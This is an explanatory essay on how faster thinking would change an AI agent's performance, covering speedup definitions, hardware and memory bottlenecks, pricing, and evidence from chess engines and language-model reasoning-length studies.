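# How Faster Thinking Would Change an AI Agent's Performance and Strategy

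## What does it mean to think faster, and how fast do AI systems think now?

Thinking speed is how much reasoning a mind does in a given amount of clock time. People's thinking speeds vary within limits. One person may solve a puzzle in half the time another needs, but nobody can read a novel in a second. Software runs faster on a faster computer and still gives the same answers, so a program that reasons as well as a person could, in principle, run at ten or a thousand times a person's pace without being any cleverer.

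The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this possibility speed superintelligence in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines that outperform people at most intellectual work. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described an economy of emulations, or ems, which are copies of human brains that run on computers at adjustable speeds. No one has built an em, but AI companies already sell the same language model (a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text by predicting what comes next) at two or more speeds, for different prices.

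### Terms

The speedup factor, k, is how many times faster an agent thinks than some other mind, with each thought of equal quality. The other mind might be a person or an earlier copy of the same agent. The condition about quality matters because anyone can answer in half the time by guessing, and that does not amount to a k of 2. Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it. Subjective time is the amount of thinking the agent fits into a period:

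subjective time = k × wall-clock time

The word "subjective" implies nothing about whether the agent experiences anything.

| Wall-clock time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10 seconds | about 17 minutes | about 12 days |
| One hour | 10 hours | about 6 weeks | about 114 years |
| One day | 10 days | about 2.7 years | about 2,700 years |

In the right-hand column, an agent can do more than a human lifetime's worth of thinking in the hour between hearing a question and answering it.

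Much reasoning consists of steps that depend on one another, as in a proof where each line uses the line before. Serial speed is how fast one chain of thought advances, and parallel capacity is how many chains can run at once. People often conflate the two as throughput, meaning total output per second. A car factory may finish a car every minute although each car spends a day on the assembly line. A second line doubles the throughput, but a customer who orders one car still waits a day. Similarly, a data centre might produce ten million tokens a second (a token is the unit in which a language model writes, roughly a short word or part of one), but if it is serving 200,000 users, each user's answer grows by only 50 tokens a second. The factor k concerns serial speed, so a larger data centre does not by itself raise it.

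Latency is the delay between receiving information and acting on it. A system can write quickly and still be slow to start. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sells a fast mode for some of its models. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, it produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, but the gain is in output speed, not in the wait for the first token. Voice systems prioritize starting quickly. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, the conversational model Gemini 4 Live starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, while its predecessor took over a second.

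### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

Speed is one of three ways Bostrom thought a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice at any speed, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading guide to the chapter where Bostrom describes these three kinds, sets out his view that each could eventually build the other two. On that view, the three differ much less in what they could eventually achieve than in what they can do directly.

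Grace compares a faster mind with a group using the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, assuming web pages also loaded ten times faster. Ten people searching at once at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one, because each must go through the same steps and the gain comes only from whoever is luckiest or best at searching. From cases like this, Grace concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, because it can do the parts of the job in turn and loses nothing to communication. A group cannot always match a fast mind, because some jobs cannot be divided.

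Grace mentions as a possible exception that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches. She answers that one fast mind could also try different approaches, one after another. That seems right for approaches the mind can think of. It is less convincing if every approach comes from the same training and has the same blind spots, which ten thousand extra hours would not obviously fix.

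The time a team of AI agents takes to finish a job can be misleading evidence about k. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its most powerful generally available model. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes how a team of 1,000 Fable agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. They took 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. That is almost nine times faster, but Fable 5.2 generates text at most 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Large formal proofs divide fairly well into lemmas, so most of the improvement probably came from better models and better division of labour, and little from any one chain of thought running faster.

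### Why a chip's speed is not a thinking speed

Claims that machines will think millions of times faster than people usually start from the hardware. Bostrom, in a book passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 firings a second and the clock speed of a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. He argues that the brain must do an enormous amount in parallel, because anything it does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. He also argues that a machine with the same abilities plus fast serial processing would have an advantage on problems that cannot be split into parts and solved in parallel.

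Ten million is not a value of k, because each tick of the clock advances only some very simple operations, and a thought takes a great many ticks in sequence. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured GPT-6 Astra, a leading model from OpenAI, at 54 tokens a second. A 2-gigahertz clock ticks 37 million times per token at that speed. A person in ordinary conversation says a word about every 0.4 seconds, long enough for a neuron at its peak rate to fire 80 times. The machine's steps are ten million times faster, but it needs so many more of them that, on a crude count of words, it is only about 16 times faster than the person.

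Heat limits how much AI systems can speed up by running their processors at a faster clock rate. Ordinary processors have stayed at a few gigahertz for about twenty years because faster switching draws more power through the same small area, which then needs more cooling. The chip maker Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many separate chips. In announcing its new CS-4 machine, Cerebras (2026) attributed higher operating frequencies to a redesign that brings twice as much power to the wafer. It also equipped each wafer with direct liquid cooling.

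A larger part of the delay comes from the way language models write. A model consists of many layers of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. To produce one token, the computer passes the text so far through all the layers in order and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the computer cannot start on it until they have been chosen. Models read text far faster than they write it because the whole prompt is available from the start and the computer can process its tokens in parallel.

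Every new token also requires the processor to fetch the weights from memory again. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, a post on the Cerebras site, describes this repeated transfer as the bottleneck on the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *deepseek v4 pro gets refreshed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per parameter, that is 49 gigabytes per token. The memory of a high-end 2025 GPU delivers about 8 terabytes a second, so one such chip would need about 6 milliseconds to read the weights and could not exceed about 160 tokens a second, however fast its clock ran. The article gives the model's actual speed as 78.1 tokens a second. Operators can raise the ceiling by spreading a model over several chips that each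 read a share of the weights, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. A model with twice as many active parameters has twice as much to read, and because bigger models tend to be better, higher quality tends to mean slower generation.

The memory bottleneck is also why fast tokens cost more than slow ones. Once a chip has fetched a block of weights, it can use them for many users' texts at once. Serving more users together makes each token cheaper because they share each fetch, but it also makes each step take longer, which slows every user's text. An operator who wants one text to advance quickly has to serve fewer people at a time, which lowers total throughput.

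Engineers have found ways around the bottleneck. Cerebras stores the weights in 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer itself and links wafers together for larger models. Another technique, speculative decoding, works on ordinary chips. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks the guesses in parallel, much as it reads a prompt, and keeps the good ones. One pass through the weights can therefore yield several tokens. Son Mühür's *Gemma 4 yeni güncellemeyle 3 kat hızlandı, kalite kaybı yok*, a Turkish news article on Google's open model Gemma 4, reports a speedup of up to three times with no loss of quality. Language models also don't have to generate one token at a time, as the dominant design does. Diffusion language models draft many tokens together and then refine them.

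Faster memory does not remove every limit on speed. Cerebras states that the CS-4 produces more than 4,400 tokens a second for a single user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, or about one token every 227 microseconds. The model uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, and one of the new wafers can read 43.2 petabytes a second, enough to read all of those parameters in roughly a tenth of a microsecond. Even if only one of the model's 36 layers is at work at any moment, the reading should take about 4 microseconds. Most of the remaining time presumably goes to calculations that must wait for other calculations and to signals that cross the wafer between them.

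### Current speeds

Several leading models write at similar rates at their standard settings. GPT-6 Astra produces 54 tokens a second, and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released earlier in 2026. DeepSeek is somewhat faster, at 78.1.

The largest jump in speed came on August 13, 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard rate of about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI opened the service to a small group of customers first and suggested using it when a few minutes matter, such as diagnosing a system failure during an outage. OpenAI's researchers had been running batches of experiments overnight and reading the results in the morning. With the faster model, they expected to fit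 several rounds into a working day.

Anthropic's gains are smaller but apply to a newer model. Fable 5.2 has an optional fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times faster for double the price, according to Mediasat. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises quick completion of whole tasks and places the model just behind "larger, slower models" on an index of general ability. A customer who switches to Neon from one of those may well get answers sooner, but they come from a different model of slightly different quality, so the comparison gives no clean value of k. Ultrafast and the Claude fast modes come much closer to the definition because they change only the pace of the same model. Anthropic states that its fast mode leaves intelligence and capabilities unchanged. Relative to its own standard copy, GPT-5.6 Sol has had a k of up to 14 since August.

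Er reports that Ultrafast finished tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional assignments, 5.6 times faster than standard Sol at the same reasoning setting, with no loss of quality. These are the vendor's own tests, and a vendor has no reason to understate the speedup, but it is still well short of 14. The gap may exist partly because 14 is an "up to" figure and partly because some parts of a job don't involve generating tokens.

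An AI system can also finish work sooner by using fewer tokens, without writing any faster. GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding jobs. A typical run with Astra took 43.4% less time and used 42.7% fewer tokens, so the drop in tokens accounts for nearly all of the drop in time. Astra also solved fewer of the problems, 63.3% against 76.7%, so part of the apparent speed may just be less work.

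A model can write quickly and still take a long time to answer, because modern models write pages of private reasoning first. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for November 2026 ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first when it runs at its maximum reasoning effort. At that setting, it took an average of 41.5 minutes per task in the firm's test set and 198 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. GPT-6 Luna, which belongs to the same generation of technology, is among the quickest models on the list at its low setting. The long wait at the top comes from a choice about how much the model thinks, and whether the extra thought is worthwhile depends on how steeply its returns diminish.

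### Comparison with people

English speakers talk at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so these rates are roughly 3.3 and 5.3 tokens a second.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 54 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 | 140 |
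| GPT-OSS-120B on the Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 1,300 | 800 |

The last two columns are not values of k, because dividing a model's token rate by a person's speaking rate compares rough working with a finished product. A person's speech is the end product of thinking, and most of the thinking leaves no words behind. A chess player, for example, can glance at a board and see a threat without putting it into words. Many of a model's tokens are the thinking itself, full of restatements and false starts. A person doing the same job might skip most of these steps or do them in some quicker form than language.

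The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour expresses about 10 bits of information a second, whatever the activity (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice). A fast typist, for instance, enters 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English text carries roughly one bit per character because so much of it is predictable. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second. At one bit per character, a four-character token carries about 4 bits, so GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second puts out 3,000 bits a second, 300 times the human rate. This roughly matches the multiple of speech in the table, as expected, because both calculations count text. Both also measure only output. The 10 bits a second are a limit on what a person can do with a thought, and nobody knows how to count the steps the brain took to reach that thought.

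A token also isn't a fixed amount of thought, even among one company's models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the newer Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a demanding version of GDPval while writing 22% fewer output tokens. If both versions wrote at the same rate, a table of token rates would show no difference between them, but the newer one would still finish sooner and do better work.

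A sounder way to compare a model with a person would be to give both the same task, hold the quality of the result fixed, and divide the person's time by the model's. This ratio, k, would vary by task. A model can draft a competent ten-page summary in a minute or two, hundreds of times faster than most people. But k would fall below 1 on a problem where the model writes an hour of fruitless reasoning and a specialist sees the solution immediately. For comparisons with people, k is therefore an average over some set of tasks, and anyone who quotes it needs to state which ones. Comparisons between two copies of one model avoid this problem because both copies generate the same tokens.

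### What speed costs

Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em would be proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Grace (2015) explains why in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An em that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice as much computing power, at about twice the cost, but the same amount of memory, because the brain it simulates is no bigger. At ordinary and high speeds, computation makes up nearly all the cost, so the total rises in proportion to speed. At very low speeds, the fixed cost of memory dominates, so slowing the em further saves almost nothing. Hanson used Grace's hardware figures to calculate the speed at which this happens, and got a middle estimate of one ten-billionth of human speed.

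When cost is proportional to speed, an em at k = 10 costs ten times as much per hour but does ten hours of thinking in that hour, so each thought costs the same. Speed would in effect be free for anyone who had a fixed amount of thinking to do and could rent the hardware for a shorter time. It would make little sense to hire ten ems at human speed for a job that one fast em could do without having to coordinate with others. Hanson expects most ems to run at around a thousand times human speed. This estimate depends on the brain's billions of neurons working in parallel, which lets a builder speed up the emulation by giving each processor fewer neurons to simulate, until communication between processors limits the speed.

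Cost rises more steeply with speed for today's language models than in Hanson's account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *fast mode* page lists $80 for the fast version. A customer who uses fast mode continuously gets up to 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price per token, and so pays up to five times as much per hour. If that pattern held at higher speeds, cost per hour would rise roughly as k to the power 1.76, whereas Hanson has it rising in proportion to k. At k = 1,000, the two differ by a factor of almost 200. OpenAI also charges more for faster service, and its *GPT-6 Astra* lists fast processing at double the usual rate and half price for customers who let their requests wait.

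Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, though, because suppliers can charge for the value of speed as well as for the hardware. Cerebras says in its announcement that fast tokens are worth more than slow ones. Two points from one company are also weak evidence of the curve's shape a few hundred times further along. New designs can shift the whole curve, too. Cerebras claims that the CS-4 produces up to ten times more output per watt than its predecessor and runs up to twice as fast.

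### How fast will future systems run?

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks people badly underestimate how fast language models could become. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern then lists improvements that nobody had yet combined. Developers could train models to reason in far fewer words, or without words. They could also shrink the models, run the chips at higher clock speeds while immersed in coolant, and build a chip with one model's weights wired into it, so that it never has to fetch them from memory. With all of these together, Gwern would not be surprised to see the task take 10 milliseconds, a further 150-fold gain and about the time a battery-powered virtual-reality headset already takes to redraw an entire scene.

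This is persuasive as an argument about physics, and the progress from 54 to 750 tokens a second on a leading model supports part of it. But several of the steps change the model. A network that has been repeatedly shrunk may not give the same answers, in which case the result is a faster but weaker model and the definition of k no longer fits. Gwern anticipates this problem and proposes running ten small models in parallel and having another pick the best answer. That works when good answers are easy to recognise, as with a program that can be checked with tests, but it helps less when judging an answer is as hard as finding one. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds.

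Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that developers will mostly use extra computing power to run bigger models that think harder, rather than to run models faster. He expects demand to drive this choice, noting that users preferred GPT-4 to the quicker GPT-3.5 for a large share of their work. For the complex decisions that matter most in an economy, he expects users to keep favouring quality over speed, until AI response times settle within a factor of 10 to 100 of human ones. He thinks AI systems might even be slower than people at some very important tasks. He accepts that speed will matter more in other applications, and offers the whole estimate as a guess.

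Barnett also argues that thinking speed is the wrong quantity to watch. Events would not move quickly in a society whose members thought a hundred times as fast as we do but each made only one decision a century. The number of good decisions made per year matters more, and subjective time is only one of the things that determine it. His opponent in the exchange replied that an economy that doubles in size every few weeks would have to design and build things very quickly, and that minds near human speed could not run it. But the reply depends on such rapid growth, and much of their disagreement is about whether AI will bring it.

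The record since then supports both men. The model at the top of the leaderboard in November 2026 took over forty minutes per task, and buyers could choose quicker ones. Standard output rates of around 50 tokens a second also fall within Barnett's range, so far as tokens can be compared with speech. But Barnett assumes that speed and quality compete for the same computing power, and Ultrafast has weakened that tradeoff. OpenAI's customers can pay to get the same answers up to 14 times faster, and the first companies to try it included the trading firm Jane Street, where a late answer may be worthless.

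Much then depends on how cost rises with speed. If cost rises in proportion to speed for language models, as Hanson describes for ems, a thought costs the same at any pace and there is little reason to run slowly. If price continues to rise more than proportionally, as it does in today's price lists, most work will run at slower, cheaper speeds and only urgent work will run fast. Barnett's limit still allows a large speedup. At the top of his range, an agent with a k of 100 fits more than three months of thinking into a day.

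## How much better do decisions get with more thinking time?

An agent that thinks k times faster can give the same answer sooner, or it can use all the time before the deadline to think k times as much. The value of the extra thought is easiest to measure when nothing changes while the agent thinks. When events keep moving, a slow answer can also be out of date, which makes speed worth more. Chess has the best measurements because the position stays the same until someone moves, and testers can give the same program more or less time and count its wins.

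### Chess engines

Chess players have Elo ratings. The difference D between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points predicts 0.91.

A k of 1,000 is about ten doublings of thinking time. If each doubling added 50 points, an assumed figure, the fast player would gain about 500 points and could expect to score about 0.95 against its former self. But the gain per doubling usually shrinks as thinking time grows.

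In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths. He found that doubling the speed was worth about 100 rating points, with smaller gains at higher levels. *Doubling of time control*, a 2016 thread on a forum for chess programmers, contains a more detailed measurement of a later engine. A tester with the username fastgm had Komodo 9.3 play 3,000-game matches against itself, each time giving one side twice as long as the other. Time per move ranged from about 0.2 seconds in the shortest games to about 50 seconds in the longest.

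| Thinking time, as a multiple of the shortest | Elo gain from the last doubling | Total Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 144 |
| 4 | 133 | 277 |
| 8 | 112 | 389 |
| 16 | 101 | 490 |
| 32 | 93 | 583 |
| 64 | 73 | 656 |
| 128 | 59 | 715 |
| 256 | 51 | 766 |

Komodo searched about 15 half-moves ahead at the shortest time setting and 30 at the longest (a half-move is one player's turn). Every doubling of thinking time added a little under two half-moves, but the extra depth changed the results less and less.

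Another contributor to fastgm's thread fitted a curve to the data, and it predicts that two more doublings, for a total of ten, would add 33 and 20 points. Together with the measured gains, that makes about 820 points, for an expected score of 0.99. This is more than the 500 points in the simple calculation because Komodo started with so little time that the early doublings were worth over 100 points each. A player who starts with plenty of time gains much less. The fitted curve levels off about 80 points above its value at 50 seconds a move, so another factor of 1,000 from there would raise the expected score only from 0.50 to 0.61. The exact figure is unreliable because the contributor chose a type of curve that has a ceiling, but the measured gains were clearly shrinking.

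Stronger engines also tend to gain less from extra time. A 2021 set of tests, *time odds matches*, gave eleven engines between one and sixteen seconds a move. Stockfish 14, the strongest, gained 38, 35, 15 and 24 points from four successive doublings. Fruit 2.1, which is about 1,000 points weaker, gained 121, 114, 124 and 112, with hardly any decline. If Stockfish gained 20 points from each of six further doublings, a k of 1,000 would add about 230 points and give an expected score of 0.79.

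Adding up gains from separate matches can exaggerate how well the version with the most thinking time would do against the one with the least. Grant (2024), in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me*, reported tests of Torch, one of the strongest chess engines of its day. Torch gained 87 rating points when its thinking time went from one second to two, and another 78 from two to four. These gains add up to 165, but in a direct match the four-second version beat the one-second version by only 139. With 32 times as long to think, Torch beat itself by 190.5 points, a score of 0.75. In a reply to Grant, John Kominek suggested that this was close to the maximum possible. Testers often use openings that favour White and have each side play White once. If the version with less time draws with White and loses with Black, its opponent gets one and a half points out of two, however long that opponent thinks.

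Draws account for part of the decline in the gain from each doubling of search size. Adam Hair tested the chess engine Gaviota at doubled search sizes and wrote in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain per doubling falls much less when draws are left out. Two strong engines may draw even though one chose better moves. Business plans and research have no such ceiling, so extra thought might keep improving them for longer. In *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos retracted earlier general claims about the gain from doubling because the figure depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

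### Human players

The psychologists Chabris and Hearst compared games that the same top grandmasters played at two speeds. Classical games allowed about three minutes a move, and rapid games allowed less than 30 seconds. They used a strong chess program to find blunders, generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet's reply to their 2003 paper, reports that they found 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 5.02 in classical games. With more than six times as long to think, the grandmasters made about 27% fewer blunders per move.

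Chabris and Hearst considered the difference substantial and took it as evidence that calculating ahead matters a great deal, but Gobet considered it small. He argued that if calculation were the main source of skill, cutting the time for it by five-sixths should have hurt play more. He attributed most of the skill to recognising familiar patterns. Gobet admits that nobody can tell whether the difference is large without knowing how often weaker players blunder. He also points out that a program used in this way detects only gross mistakes, while games between top players are often decided by an accumulation of small ones, so the count may understate the benefit of the extra time.

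Other evidence suggests that experts keep most of their strength when they have to hurry. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. He performed roughly 100 points below his usual rating. Gobet and Simon called this drop slight, although a rating that low would have put him around tenth in the world. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) judged that Magnus Carlsen plausibly played better in the rapid games that decided that year's world championship than in the twelve classical games before them, even though he had a quarter of the time in the rapid games. But he won in three rapid games, which is a very small sample.

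Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz tournaments, where players have five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in the players' ratings, so the better players are mostly still better when everyone hurries. This doesn't show that they play nearly as well as they do at normal speed, because a time limit that made everyone much worse by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

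### Language models

Researchers can vary a language model's thinking time by changing how many tokens of private reasoning it may write before it answers. The computation a trained model uses for this reasoning is called test-time compute.

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measures how accuracy changes with the number of thinking tokens. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at a set length, and if it stopped sooner, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. For the model R1-32B, accuracy at first rose by 3.2% for every 500 tokens. The gains then shrank, and beyond 12,000 tokens further reasoning lowered accuracy. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while accuracy on hard ones kept improving up to about 8,000.

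By a rough calculation, a model with a 30-second deadline can write about 1,600 tokens at 54 tokens a second, a typical standard rate. That is enough for the easy problems. At the 750 tokens a second of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, it can write 22,500. If it had the same curve as R1-32B, it would do best on a hard problem by stopping at 8,000 tokens, after about 11 seconds. The speedup would still improve its answers a lot, but only up to a k of about 5. Beyond that, it would make sense to use more speed to answer sooner.

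The point at which more thinking stops helping varies widely. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on two sets of routine mathematics problems was already flat at 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. On AIME, a difficult high-school competition, accuracy never settled, because some attempts failed to reach a conclusion at any budget. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that two small models kept improving on a hard set of problems beyond 32,000 tokens. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across open models, each doubling of computation raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, similar to the effect of doublings in chess. Accuracy eventually levelled off, but later on harder tests.

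Even the largest gains often come from a short period of thought. *ReasonLab* (2026) tested four model families on multiple-choice questions. Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.10. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added at most 2.10 points for any family. But at the medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed. The gain was small partly because the models stopped before reaching the limit, so it is weak evidence of what eight times as much thinking would do.

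Gains were larger in *GIM* (2026), which compared leading models at low and high thinking settings on problems that combine several mental skills. Claude 4.6 Opus improved by 0.92 logits and GPT-5.4 by 0.62. A logit is a unit for measuring odds, and on a problem that a model had an even chance of solving, these gains would raise the chance to about 72% and 65%. The paper compares them to the gap between two distinct frontier models. From low to medium thinking, performance improved most on spatial problems, followed by quantitative and procedural ones, and least on problems about satisfying constraints.

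### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Models often keep thinking after they have found the right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes cases where this only wastes time from cases where the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured both effects in six models. Between 41% and 74% of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below the peak. These figures probably overstate what a model could gain by stopping earlier, because the peak was located afterwards using the correct answers. An agent still working on a problem has to guess whether it has reached its best answer.

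In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. It tried to use all the information in the question, including the irrelevant parts. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five distractions.

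The result for R1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers ranked five answers to each question by length and found that the longer ones were more often wrong. But a model may write more because it is already failing to solve the problem, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. When the researchers instead asked R1 to reason for longer, its accuracy didn't fall in this way. Opus 4's accuracy did, so the extra reasoning does seem to have caused errors in that model. *Concise-9B* also found that longer reasoning was less often correct on most of the tests that still challenged the models, partly because hard problems take longer. A larger token limit still helped, because it let the model finish.

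Whether extra reasoning does harm also depends on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on questions containing distracting Python code when researchers asked it to think harder. Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on ordinary arithmetic tests. When models estimated students' grades, longer reasoning led them to rely on plausible but irrelevant details, but giving them a few worked examples largely fixed the problem. These models are now several generations old, and later ones may handle the same questions better.

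Thinking longer may not help when the model lacks a fact. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. On one test, GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers rose by over 15 percentage points when its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The extra errors came mostly from questions that models had declined to answer when they reasoned less. In one example, a model began by saying that an event was "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of a wrong date.

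Zhao and colleagues also explain why more thinking could not have fixed this. Nobody can work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, by reasoning. Whatever the model knows about it is stored in weights that don't change while it thinks, so reasoning can help the model retrieve that information but can't add to it. That would be true even if k were a million, although the model would then have plenty of time to look the birthday up.

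### Can speed replace quality?

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised a more general doubt in a 1993 essay. He questioned whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. A dog can't learn algebra just by thinking for longer, and people might likewise be unable to match what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence.

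Chess gives this some support. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied how masters think, remarked that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. By that account, having 180 times as long to think didn't make up for the amateur's weaker understanding. The remark summarized de Groot's observations and wasn't a measurement, but engine testers have measured how much extra time a weaker engine needs. *Useful data*, a collection of results from the Stockfish project, compares Stockfish 17 with the older Stockfish 14. The older engine needed about six times as long to play equally well in fast games, and about sixteen times as long in games that were six times slower. So extra time did make up for lower quality, but the older engine needed proportionally more of it when both engines had more time to begin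 with.

The usual reply to Vinge is that a person with unlimited time, unlike a dog, can write things down, check their work, try another method, read a textbook and practise. With pencil and paper, they can also follow any procedure that a computer can, including the program of a mind better than their own, so the dog comparison is misleading about what is possible in principle. In practice, the procedure may be hopelessly long. Working out one token of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output by hand would take at least 49 billion multiplications, one for each active parameter. At one per second, without sleep, that is over 1,500 years. A person with a k of a million could do it in about 14 hours. They would also need to have the better program already, and inventing it could be the hardest part.

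Learning is a stronger reason to expect large gains from speed. At k = 1,000, an agent gets 2.7 years of thought in a day, which is enough time for a person to become good at a new subject. The language-model experiments above don't measure this, because the models could use what they had written earlier in the same attempt but didn't practise, retrain or carry new skills over to the next problem. An agent that learned as it worked could gain much more from extra thinking time than these models did, at least on subjects it could learn by thinking or by studying material it already had.

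Speed, like Gwern's team of small models, is most likely to make up for lower quality when good answers are easier to recognise than to find. Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?*, written when OpenAI's first reasoning models were new, reported that researchers saw the same pattern, with the clearest gains in code and mathematics and smaller ones in poems and translations, which people judge by taste. Quality matters more when the agent lacks a crucial concept or can't tell a deep idea from a shallow one, because it may then spend its extra time improving the wrong answer.

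### What parallel copies could also do

Some of these gains don't require a fast mind. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has probability p of success, and the agent can recognise a correct answer. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. A thousand copies working at normal speed for an hour would have the same chance as one copy at k = 1,000 making its attempts one after another. If p is zero, as it is for Vinge's dog attempting algebra, both fail. The fast copy does better if it learns from its failures, because its later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

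Chess engines can also get much of the gain from extra time through parallel computing. *Useful data* reports that, in games of about a minute a side, Stockfish gained 218 points from eight times as much time and 179 from running on eight threads (streams of computation that run at the same time). If each doubling of time adds the same number of points, eight threads were equivalent to about 5.5 times the speed. *Stockfish 8*, a forum discussion of an older version, puts two threads at about 1.91 times the speed of one. The threads share a table of positions they have already examined, so unlike isolated copies, they can use each other's results. Chess suits parallel computing because an engine can explore many continuations separately.

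Parallel copies help little with work that has to happen in order, such as long derivations, learning a subject where each topic builds on the last, or revising a plan after finding out why the previous version failed.

The history of science offers a rough comparison. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, arguing that a field can absorb only so many discoveries however many people work in it. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If organisation is the cause, a single very fast scientist would avoid much of the problem, because they would already know their own results, but if easy discoveries are running out, the fast scientist would exhaust them too, and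 sooner.

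## How much does speed help when the world does not wait?

The chess positions and exam questions in the last section stayed the same while the player or model thought. Most tests of AI agents work this way too, even when the task is a video game. The tester pauses the game until the model answers, applies the answer, and runs the game to the next decision, so a model that takes a minute over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a tenth of a second.

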